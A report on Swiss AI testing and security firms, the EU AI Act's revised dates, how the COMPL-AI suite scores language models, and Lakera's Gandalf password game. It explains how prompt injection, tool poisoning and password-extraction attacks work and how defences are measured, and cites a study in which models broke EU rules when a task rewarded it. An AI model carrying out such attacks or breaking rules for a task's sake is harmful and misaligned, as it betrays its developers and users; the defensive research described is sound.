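# Swiss AI assurance and security companies: LatticeFlow, Lakera and others

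## What Swiss AI assurance and security firms sell, and which rules create the demand

AI assurance is the testing, documenting or certifying of an AI system to give others grounds to rely on it. AI security is the work of preventing attackers from making such a system do what they want. Switzerland has a small group of companies in both fields, several founded by researchers from ETH Zurich. The two main ones in this report are LatticeFlow AI, which tests AI models and sells software for supervising them, and Lakera, which filters the inputs and outputs of language models. The Israeli security company Check Point bought Lakera in 2025. Part of the market for these companies comes from the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that also binds foreign companies whose AI is used in the EU. Switzerland has no general AI act.

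### Tests, governance software and live protection

Companies hire testing firms to find out how a language model fails before they put it in front of customers. The firm tests the model, or the whole application around it, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and red teaming, which means authorized attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. The buyer is usually the team that builds or deploys the system. LatticeFlow AI gives that team ready-made evaluation suites, hostile inputs generated for its application, and findings on security holes, invented facts, bias, leaked data and breaches of rules. It also tests AI agents, systems in which a model plans several steps and calls other software to carry them out, and this includes examining which tools the agent has permission to use. With ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, LatticeFlow built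 COMPL-AI, a free, open-source set of tests that measures language models against the EU AI Act. Free tests like these presumably also serve as advertising for the paid ones.

An AI governance platform is software that an organisation uses to list its AI systems, assign rules to them and store evidence that the rules are met. Compliance and risk departments buy it more often than engineering departments do. The customer first identifies its AI systems and then picks a rule set, which the platform breaks into technical checks, attaching the test results to each one. LatticeFlow's pitch in *Control AI Risk in the Agentic World* is that most companies still do this work in "PowerPoints, checklists, and PDFs". In September 2026, the firm introduced a managed service that combines the platform with its own experts, for customers who would rather not run the software themselves.

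Live protection defends a system already in use against prompt attacks (often called prompt injection). A prompt attack is text written to make a language model depart from its intended task, whether a user types it or someone hides it in a document or web page that the model reads. Firms sell guardrails, which are filters or instructions that block unwanted inputs to, or outputs from, the model. Lakera's product, Lakera Guard, is now called Check Point AI Guardrails, and customers can use it as a cloud service or run it on their own machines. According to Lakera's *AI Agent Security Overview*, an application that uses agents passes each prompt, tool call and tool response to the filter, which blocks whatever the customer's policy does not allow. The product also keeps an inventory of a company's agents and gives each a risk rating. The buyer is the security team, which gets a service that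 makes a decision on every request.

Lakera's filter catches over 97.6% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.16% of harmless prompts, according to Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues in *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*. They work for Citi Ventures, which was announcing its own investment in Lakera, and they attribute the figures only to "user testing". AWS Marketplace lists a subscription for ten million requests a year. If the figures are accurate and one request in a thousand is an attack, the filter would stop about 9,760 of the 10,000 attacks and let 240 through, but it would also block roughly 16,000 harmless requests. Most of the blocked requests would therefore be harmless, and that share would be higher if attacks were rarer.

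These products now overlap. Lakera's agent inventory is effectively governance software, LatticeFlow monitors systems in production, and both firms attack their customers' systems on request.

### LatticeFlow, Lakera and the other firms

LatticeFlow was incorporated in Zurich in July 2020, according to TOP 100 Swiss Startups' *LatticeFlow AG* (2025). LatticeFlow AI's *Driven by People. Grounded in Science. Powered by Swiss Precision* names four founders, all professors or researchers from ETH: Petar Tsankov, the chief executive; Pavol Bielik, the chief technology officer; and the professors Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause. Their fields are machine learning, symbolic reasoning and formal methods, which are used to prove mathematically how a program will behave. Tsankov and Vechev are Bulgarian, which partly explains why the firm opened an engineering office in Sofia in December 2021. The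 office was later next door to INSAIT.

In 2021, three years before the EU AI Act became law, LatticeFlow was selling a platform for "robust and reliable" models, meaning models that keep working when real conditions differ from those in the laboratory. LatticeFlow AI's *LatticeFlow expands to Sofia to accelerate development of robust AI models* (2021) listed Siemens, the Swiss Federal Railways, the US Department of Defense and Germany's federal office for information security among the company's users. By July 2026 LatticeFlow AI (2026) was calling itself a pioneer of "evidence-based AI risk and governance". The core technical work still seems to be finding out where a model breaks, but the customers have shifted from engineers towards compliance staff.

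Lakera has weaker ties to ETH than its Zurich address suggests. It was founded in February 2021 by David Haber (chief executive), Matthias Kraft (chief technology officer) and Mateo Rojas-Carulla (chief scientist). Haber has a computer science degree from Imperial College London, according to The Org's *David Haber*. Kraft has a doctorate in theoretical physics from Imperial, according to Inovia Capital's *Matthias Kraft biography*. Rojas-Carulla was a doctoral student in a joint programme of Cambridge and Tübingen. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mateo Rojas-Carulla*, he worked there on transfer learning, the study of how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another.

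Lakera's origins owe more to aviation than to any university. Haber and Kraft encountered the problem of safety-critical AI at Daedalean, an autonomous flight company, where Haber became head of AI and Kraft ran visual positioning. Lakera also advertises founders from Google and Meta, but only Rojas-Carulla fits that description in the biographies given by Carbonara and colleagues. The company became widely known through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. Lakera uses the players' attacks as training data. Its Zurich headquarters is now the base of Check Point's centre for AI security.

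Invariant Labs is an ETH spin-off founded in 2024. It builds tools for observing, auditing and securing AI agents, and it did early work on tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description an agent reads before using a tool. The security company Snyk bought it in June 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Snyk had already bought another ETH spin-off, DeepCode, which Snyk Labs describes as the backbone of its product for finding flaws in code.

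SGS is a large listed group that does inspection and certification of all kinds. In AI, it runs the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate for trustworthy digital services, which it took over in early 2025. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that a 2024 revision extended the label to cover transparency, risk management, bias and the ethics of training data. The label is voluntary, and companies that offer digital services to the public buy it to show to their users.

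### The EU AI Act and its moving dates

The Act sorts AI by use. It bans a short list of practices and sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive areas such as education or critical infrastructure, or built into certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Makers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and, under Article 15, make it accurate, robust and secure against attack. Article 50 adds transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry few or no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can serve many tasks, such as large language models.

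The Act can apply to Swiss companies because it covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and providers and users outside the EU when the system's output is used inside it. A Zurich firm that sells an employer in Munich software for ranking job applicants has the duties of a high-risk provider. Using the same software to rank applicants in Bern for a job there falls outside the Act, as long as nobody uses the result in the EU. LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* describes the law to customers as covering organisations abroad "whose AI impacts EU citizens". This is looser than the legal test, which does not depend on citizenship.

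The high-risk duties should have started on 2 August 2026. They did not. Six days earlier an amending law came into force, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives one reason for the delay: lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines in hand before the duties began. The calendar as of December 2026 looks like this:

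| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application; full enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
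| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI embedded in products |

The omnibus relaxed one part of the Act and tightened another. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, sets out the new bans, which took effect this month. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. Before the change took effect, ComplexDiscovery stressed that the August 2026 date still applied to everything the omnibus had not moved, so a company that thinks the whole Act is delayed is mistaken.

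### Switzerland's sectoral approach

Swiss authorities apply existing laws to AI. The data protection act governs AI that handles personal data, product safety law covers AI inside machines and medical devices, and each sector's supervisor oversees its own field. FINMA, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, has published its expectations on AI risk. According to Chambers, the federal data protection commissioner recently examined how the platform X used personal data to train its model Grok and found it lawful because users could opt out, and also cleared a retailer's "intelligent" cameras at self-service checkouts because they could not recognise faces. Because these inquiries applied a general law to particular facts, they offer little that a testing firm could turn into a standard suite of tests.

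At the end of 2023 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, ordered a review of whether this was enough. On 12 February 2025 it decided to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, and to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible. Rules across all sectors would be limited to matters involving fundamental rights, such as data protection and non-discrimination. Non-binding measures, including industry standards and voluntary commitments, would supplement the legislation. Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025. The treaty is aimed mainly at states, and Chambers considers it uncertain how far, if at all, the Swiss rules will bind private companies.

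The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* promised a draft bill for public consultation by the end of 2026, but the draft has not appeared. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim report instead, and Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* gives spring 2027 as the new date for the consultation. The communications office published two papers in October: a survey of what each sector is already doing or planning, and a toolkit for associations and companies writing voluntary AI codes. After cantons, parties and interest groups comment on the draft bill, the government revises it and sends it to parliament, so binding rules are probably still some years away.

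### Why Swiss firms sell compliance with an EU law

Swiss companies that sell into the EU have to meet EU rules whatever the Swiss government decides. A federal working group counted 33 EU digital measures that matter for Switzerland (IK-EUDP, *Die Schweiz und die Digitalpolitik der Europäischen Union*, 2025). According to BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), the government's review of AI law named access to foreign markets as one of the aims of any Swiss regulation. LatticeFlow has had customers in Germany and the United States since its early years, so it had little reason to build a product around Swiss law alone.

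The form of the law also matters because a compliance product needs a text that someone can break into checks. The EU Act supplies numbered articles, with technical standards to follow. Swiss engineers can help shape those standards even though Switzerland is outside the EU. In spring 2026 the Swiss standards association invited comments on a draft European standard on quality management under the Act. Swiss law has nothing comparable for AI in general, but in finance, FINMA's guidance gives sellers a local text to work from.

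EU law accounts for only part of the market, though. LatticeFlow AI's website lists six rule sets. Two are articles of the EU AI Act (15 and 50) and one is FINMA's guidance. The other three are not law. They are a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and two lists of the ten worst security risks from OWASP, a non-profit group for software security. The website is weak evidence of what customers buy, but it suggests that a good part of the demand would survive without the Act. The case is stronger for Lakera, since a company that fears prompt attacks needs a filter whether or not any law requires one.

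Article 15 is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so a company with a stand-alone high-risk system can now legally put off its robustness testing until late 2027, and some surely will. Companies have less room to wait with systems that take a long time to build, because a hiring or grading tool designed today may still be in use when the duties take effect. LatticeFlow launched its combined platform on 15 July 2026, after lawmakers had approved the delay. Its announcement focused on autonomous agents whose behaviour changes too fast for documents and one-off assessments to keep up.

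## How COMPL-AI turns the EU AI Act into tests of language models

COMPL-AI, a free test suite released in October 2024, interprets the articles of the EU AI Act as measurable properties of a language model and includes software to measure them. Earlier free tools were mostly questionnaires that helped a company work out its risk category. The Act gives developers little guidance because lawmakers wrote it in broad terms and left room for judges and later technical standards. For example, it requires AI to allow "appropriate traceability and explainability" but does not specify what to measure or how much is enough.

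### From the law to a score

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from six ethical principles in Recital 27 of the Act: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; and social and environmental well-being. The recital also mentions accountability, but the researchers left it out because the recital does not define it. A recital is an introductory passage that explains a law's aims but creates no duties. The Act's duties come from its articles and annexes. The researchers sorted these duties under the six principles and translated them into technical requirements, their term for measurable properties of a model that follow from one or more articles.

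COMPL-AI covers the Act's duties for high-risk systems, for general-purpose AI models and for the most powerful of those models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Each requirement is tagged with the categories it applies to, and developers have to identify the ones relevant to them. The published evaluation tests every model against all the requirements, regardless of tag.

Cyberattack resilience is an example of how COMPL-AI turns a legal requirement into a score. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err. Guldimann and colleagues test the model without the software around it, so they narrowed the requirement to prompt attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to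 ignore its safety training. They chose two existing benchmarks. TensorTrust, whose attacks come from an online game, measures whether an attacker can divert the model from its task or make it reveal its instructions. LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios in which the model must keep to given rules. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.312 on the first and 0.23 on the second, an average of 0.27. Much of Article 15(5) goes untested, since neither benchmark covers detecting or responding to attacks.

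Every benchmark result becomes a number from 0 to 1, with higher being better, but the conversions differ, so a score of 0.5 can mean pure guessing on one test and resisting half the attacks on another. To test robustness to small changes in wording, the researchers alter 500 multiple-choice questions in ten ways, including typos, dialect and filler words. They divide the accuracy on the altered questions by the accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. Another test has the model forecast a quantity that can only move one way, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by each of five future dates. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between forecasts and dates, which runs from −1 to 1, so forecasts in random order would score about 0.5. In a third test, the model is given a yes-or-no question with its answer, then a slightly changed question whose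 answer is the opposite. Mistral-7B scored 0.283 on this test, well below what random guessing would score, probably because it tends to repeat the answer it was just given.

COMPL-AI then averages benchmark scores into a requirement score, requirement scores into a principle score, and principle scores into an overall score, with equal weights at each step. The researchers justify the equal weights by noting that the Act does not rank its requirements. Some tests still count for more than others, because a test has more weight when its requirement has fewer tests or its principle has fewer requirements. MMLU, a large general-knowledge exam, is one of five tests under one of four scored transparency requirements. For an open model, it makes up 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/5 of the overall score, or 1%, while the single copyright test makes up 10%.

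### What the suite could not test

COMPL-AI derives 18 technical requirements from the Act, 12 of which have benchmarks, according to *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for checking language models against the Act. None of the requirements comes from the principle of human agency and oversight, because it concerns how people deploy and control a system, and COMPL-AI's researchers found nothing in it to require of the model itself.

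Two of the six unscored requirements, corrigibility and explainability, have no accepted measure. Corrigibility comes from Article 7, under which how easily a system's outcome can be corrected or reversed is one factor in whether a use counts as high-risk. It has no clear technical definition and depends heavily on the rest of the system. Explainability comes from Article 13. A model can write an explanation of its answer, but Guldimann and colleagues consider such explanations too unreliable to count.

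The other four are closer to paperwork: a general description of the model, a summary of its risks, a summary of its evaluations, and its environmental impact. For environmental impact, the developer fills in a form about hardware, power draw and training time, and the software uses it to calculate energy use and carbon footprint. *VERA* treats the missing environmental score as a problem that engineers can solve, since energy is a physical quantity.

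Some of the benchmarks did not work in practice. One checks the models' training data for toxic text and for negative sentiment around words for sensitive groups, but the researchers could not run it because they had no access to that data. The privacy test gives the model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether it supplies private details, such as an email address. The researchers had to guess what the models had seen in training, and they used part of the Pile, a public text collection. The test found no memorisation in any model, so every model scored 1. The copyright test checks for recall of certain popular books, and every model scored at least 0.98. Guldimann and colleagues call the privacy and copyright tests "largely ineffective".

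Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that machines can recognise it. COMPL-AI looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, and needs the developer to supply a way of detecting it. No developer did, so every model scored 0 on traceability.

### The 2024 results

The researchers evaluated 12 models, nine open and three closed. All are now old, and the scores are of historical interest as a description of models. They are still the best illustration of how the method behaves. These are the five principle scores for the two highest-ranked models and one of the two lowest:

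| Principle | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| **Overall (average of the five)** | **0.84** | **0.82** | **0.72** |

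The models differ most on robustness, where scores range from 0.40 to 0.83, but Mistral-7B's overall score is only 0.12 below GPT-4 Turbo's. More than half of Mistral-7B's total comes from its near-perfect marks for privacy and well-being. The privacy mark comes from the two tests that the researchers themselves distrust, and the well-being mark comes entirely from tests of toxic and harmful output, on which all 12 models did well. Averaging only the other three principles gives GPT-4 Turbo 0.74 and Mistral-7B 0.55, which widens the gap to 0.19.

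The same thing happens within individual categories, such as fairness. Mistral-7B scored a perfect 1.00 on a test of whether a person's sex affects the model's judgement of their income, but 0.02 on a test of whether it gives similar recommendations to people from different groups. The average is 0.51, which is far from both scores.

The order of the top two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, means little because only two of the five tests of robustness and predictability were run on Claude 3 Opus, whose interface limited what outsiders could run. It scored 0.81 in that category against GPT-4 Turbo's 0.90, but the gap is about 0.01 on the two tests run on both models. Some of the closed models' capability scores also come from their developers' reports.

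Models with strong general abilities did not always do well on other measures. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.71 on capabilities, which was high for an open model, but its fairness score of 0.37 was the lowest of all the models. Yi-34B denied being human in only 36% of 74 scenarios designed to test this, while much smaller models did so almost every time.

Some launch coverage gave higher totals. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024) put Claude 3 Opus at 0.89, using a leaderboard that LatticeFlow published. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* gives 0.89 for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo and notes that the totals in LatticeFlow's model reports differ from the paper's. The most likely reason is that the leaderboard left out the zero for traceability, the only requirement that every model failed. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score rises from 0.71 to 0.95 and Claude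 3 Opus's from 0.64 to 0.96, and both overall scores become 0.89. This would also explain why Reuters reported that all the models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral averaged 0.75 or more, when five of them are below that in the paper.

### Scores and legal compliance

None of these numbers establishes that a model complies with the law. The COMPL-AI paper includes a disclaimer that the framework "is not an official auditing software" and that nobody should read its results as legally binding. COMPL-AI has no pass mark because there were no official standards on which to base one.

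Even with a pass mark, the scores would not establish whether a model complies with the Act. Mistral-7B's 0.27 for cyberattack resilience does not put it in breach of Article 15(5), which covers high-risk systems. That duty would apply if someone built a hiring tool on the model, for example, but compliance would then also depend on any guardrails around it. Nor does a perfect privacy score establish compliance if the test cannot detect violations. Guldimann and colleagues conclude that no model they examined was compliant, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training and data, which can be judged without a benchmark.

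COMPL-AI has the narrower stated purpose of letting developers assess their own models and see where to improve. The paper says it does not aim "to present a public leaderboard". The scores are useful for that purpose, however a court would interpret them. A developer can run the suite on two versions of a model and compare individual tests to see whether the new version resists attacks better.

LatticeFlow AI (2024) went further when it announced the launch, which included a public leaderboard. It said that several strong models "fall short of meeting regulatory requirements", pointing to scores of around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness. COMPL-AI has no pass mark, so these scores cannot show that a model falls short of a legal requirement.

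European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the study and platform "as a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". Reuters reported that LatticeFlow and its partners had kept the Commission informed during development, but that the Commission cannot verify external tools. On its website, LatticeFlow AI now describes COMPL-AI as "Welcomed by the EU AI Office" and leaves out the "first step". The claim has some basis, since the office is part of the Commission and, according to Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, the ETH researchers sent it their results. On the same page, the company promises "hard evidence to prove compliance" when describing its commercial platform, and a hurried reader could easily think the Commission had welcomed that too.

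### The second version and the Swiss model Apertus

The public leaderboard did not keep pace with new models. LatticeFlow added results for Google's Gemini in late 2024, and the file history of its *compl-ai-board* shows no further changes in about the nine months to September 2025.

*COMPL-AI*, the code repository from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a rebuilt second version of the test suite that runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The developers wanted tests that remain hard for the strongest models and whose answers have not leaked into training data. The new version keeps some of the old benchmarks but scores them differently. For example, a model now writes out its answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas the first version used the probabilities the model gave to each option. The developers warn against comparing scores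 between the two versions, even on the same benchmark.

By March 2026 the repository listed 27 tests. Nine measure capabilities, including advanced mathematics and real software repairs, up from five in the first version. A new group called societal alignment covers honesty and factual accuracy. The list no longer has tests for copyright, user privacy, training data or traceability. Dropping them makes averages more informative because it removes the near-automatic scores of 1 and the automatic scores of 0. It also leaves the principle of privacy and data governance with no benchmark. The developers describe the update as unfinished, so some of these tests may return.

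ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the open language model Apertus in September 2025. They designed it with the Act's data rules in mind, so it seems an obvious model to test with COMPL-AI. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports safety results on separate benchmarks but gives no COMPL-AI scores. Two of those benchmarks, on social bias and toxic text, also appear in COMPL-AI. The team chose not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks, since anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and left that job to guardrails in the finished product. Apertus would therefore lose marks in a suite that tests the model alone.

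LatticeFlow did test Apertus on the day of its release, using a different method. According to LatticeFlow AI's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?*, the model without guardrails rejected at most 21.2% of prompt attacks and jailbreaks. With the right guardrails, it rejected up to 99%, while 98.4% of ordinary requests still got through. To assess legal compliance, the company relied on documents. Training Apertus took less computing power than the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so as an open model it mainly needs a public summary of its training data and a copyright policy. It has both, and LatticeFlow declared it "EU AI Act–ready" without citing a COMPL-AI score. For a model of this kind, checking documents is closer to what the law requires than running benchmarks. LatticeFlow called its evaluation independent, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues list Andreas Krause, one of LatticeFlow's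 founders, among the Apertus project's advisers.

An independent study, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), has since given the training-data summary 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the highest marks of any summary assessed. LatticeFlow's security figures are for the first release, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announces a successor that also handles images and audio.

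### The Code of Practice and what public benchmarks miss

When COMPL-AI came out, experts were drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, and the researchers offered their work as a starting point. The finished Code, published in 2025, is voluntary. Developers can use it to support compliance with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 55, on systemic risk. One run of a test suite covers only a small part of the process the Code sets out for the most powerful models, in which developers continually identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

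The Code and COMPL-AI also focus on different dangers. COMPL-AI follows the six principles, so it tests for bias, toxicity and consistency. The Code's part on systemic risk deals with harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the March 2026 list, COMPL-AI's two security benchmarks measure how well a model withstands attacks, but no benchmark measures how much it could help an attacker. The developers still listed covering the Code's safety and security chapter as a goal.

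In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured the gap for public benchmarks in general. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and the BBQ bias test that COMPL-AI also uses. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each one with whichever of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies the question tests. The researchers chose this model after comparing three candidates with human experts on 597 questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

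On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

Even in the well-covered areas, coverage is weaker than it appears. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, where a wrong answer may only show that the model does not know something. The zeros apply only to six public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out more specialised tests, including SecureBio, which their own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a developer cannot meet the Code with popular public benchmarks alone.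 It did not evaluate COMPL-AI as a suite, though COMPL-AI draws on the same stock of tests.

The Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, tried to test models more directly against the law. It put them into ten scenarios drawn from the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, on topics including manipulation and the misuse of personal data. *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted lawfully in about 54% of cases. The worst acted unlawfully in 93%, according to IT Brief UK. Unlike COMPL-AI's scores, which look far better, these figures measure what a model does when a task gives it an incentive to break a rule. The ten scenarios are also a small sample of what the two laws cover.

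*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes AIReg-Bench, a benchmark that tests how closely language models match legal experts when judging whether invented excerpts of technical documentation comply with the Act. The benchmark addresses the paperwork that COMPL-AI handles with forms, though a good judgement of a document still depends on the document being true.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) sets explicit pass marks, which COMPL-AI lacks. It turns the Act's technical duties into 43 criteria that software can check, and it publishes every threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and they acknowledge that a "failure" is a gap relative to their reading of Articles 8 to 15. Others can reasonably disagree with that reading until official standards and enforcement settle it.

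## How Lakera's Gandalf game measures defences against prompt attacks

Lakera has run its password game, Gandalf, since May 2023 and uses the players' attempts to study how well different defences work. Like real attackers, players who fail read the reply and try something else. This makes their attacks more realistic than the fixed set that COMPL-AI's security tests replay against every model.

### Why language models are open to prompt attacks

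In an application built on a language model, the model's input usually starts with a system prompt, in which the developer tells the model what its job is. The user's message follows, along with any documents or web pages the application has fetched. The model receives all of this as text, and nothing enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions and the material the model is supposed to work on. If an attacker puts an instruction into that material, the model may follow it.

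*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) compares prompt attacks to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models don't separate the two. They are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and prompt attacks exploit the same ability. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) therefore describes these weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched".

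Developers can defend a model by putting a filter like Lakera's around it, changing its behaviour through a stricter system prompt or further training, or rewriting incoming text to remove anything that looks like an attack. All of these defences can hinder ordinary users.

### How the game works

Gandalf began as a project at one of Lakera's internal hackathons. The model's system prompt contains a password, and the player writes messages to get the model to reveal it. Players type their guess into a separate box, and a correct guess opens the next level, which has a stronger defence.

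Gandalf also uses correct passwords to label attacks as successful. A player who enters the right password has almost certainly found an attack that worked, so nobody has to judge what the prompt was meant to do. Many attack datasets instead label prompts by whether they look malicious, which can miss subtle prompts that work and include obvious ones that fail.

More than a million people have played Gandalf and sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Lakera says almost 17% of players reached the final level. The game was still online in May 2026, when a journalist played it for ITWeb Brainstorm's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026).

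### Weighing security against usefulness

A filter that blocks every message is perfectly secure and useless. Pfister and colleagues therefore measure attackers and ordinary users separately. Their unit is the session, a series of messages from one person. The attacker failure rate, Q, is the share of attackers who never get through, however many times they try. The session completion rate, R, is the share of ordinary users who finish without the defence blocking them. The developer then chooses the defence with the highest value of

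V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the developer cares about ordinary users relative to security.

Suppose defence A stops 90% of attackers but lets only 70% of ordinary users finish (Q = 0.90, R = 0.70). Defence B stops 75% of attackers and lets 95% of ordinary users finish. A bank that mostly cares about security might set λ at 0.2. A then scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86 and B scores 0.79, so the bank should choose A. A shop that cares equally about security and usability would set λ at 0.5, which gives A 0.80 and B 0.85. The two defences tie at λ = 0.375.

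The formula doesn't determine what λ should be. It also counts all successful attacks equally, although a developer could weight them by severity.

### The 2024 experiment

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, Lakera ran a special version of the game as a randomised trial and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. It randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a tool that summarises text, or a chatbot that should only discuss wizards. Everyone first played an undefended level, then one with a short instruction to protect the password. Three middle levels followed in random order, and the last level combined their defences.

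To measure the cost to ordinary users, the researchers sent two sets of harmless prompts to the general chatbot. One had 1,000 everyday requests from a public dataset. The other had 60 requests that they wrote to resemble attacks, such as questions about codes and passwords. These are the results for the general chatbot with GPT-4:

| Defence | Attackers who failed | Everyday prompts wrongly blocked | Borderline prompts wrongly blocked |
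|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | – | – |
| Short instruction | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short instruction and word filter | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short instruction and a second model call that checks the answer | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The combined defence looks weaker than the long instruction it contains. This is almost certainly because it was used on the last level, which players reached only by beating all the earlier ones, so it faced the most skilled attackers. Of the players who got that far, 2.9% beat it in the general chatbot, 6.3% in the summarising tool and 6.4% in the wizard chatbot. Those shares are much lower than the 22% success rate implied by the table, perhaps because many players who unlocked the level never tried it.

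Players solved fewer levels on average when the application had a narrower task. With GPT-4, they solved 1.73 levels in the general chatbot, 1.37 in the wizard chatbot and 1.28 in the summarising tool. A model with one task is less likely to comply with an unusual request, so developers may gain some security just by limiting what an application does.

#### Combining defences

The researchers also tested whether the three middle defences catch the same attacks. They took the last prompt from each session at those levels, removed the ones that the short instruction alone could stop, and sent the rest to all three defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three. Each defence caught some attacks that the other two missed, which is a good reason to use several at once.

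The best way to combine the three defences depends on λ. Blocking a prompt when any defence flags it gave a Q of 0.87 and an R of 0.62, using the borderline prompts. Blocking only when all three flag it gave a Q of 0.15 and an R of 0.99. Blocking on any flag scores higher at λ = 0.5 (0.75 against 0.57) but lower at λ = 0.75 (0.68 against 0.78). The researchers then tried every possible rule, including ones that block on some combinations of flags but not others. The best of these scored 0.79 and 0.85, higher than both simple rules.

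#### Ending suspicious sessions

Even attackers who eventually succeed have usually had earlier attempts flagged. Pfister and colleagues found that, with the combined defence, ending each session after three flagged attempts would have stopped 75% of the successful attacks that none of the filters had caught.

How often ordinary users reach the limit of three flags depends heavily on what they write. If the defence wrongly flags 1.9% of prompts, as it did for everyday requests to GPT-4, fewer than one in a thousand harmless sessions of ten prompts would reach the limit. At the 26.3% rate for borderline requests, about half would. Both estimates assume that false alarms are independent, as the researchers' own calculation does. An IT help desk, where people often ask about passwords, would need a more lenient limit than a recipe website.

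#### Hidden costs and limits

Defensive instructions can make answers worse without blocking anything. With the long instruction, GPT-4's typical answer to a harmless request was about 15% shorter than with no defence, and its content changed somewhat. Shorter answers aren't always worse, but the session completion rate wouldn't reflect any loss of quality.

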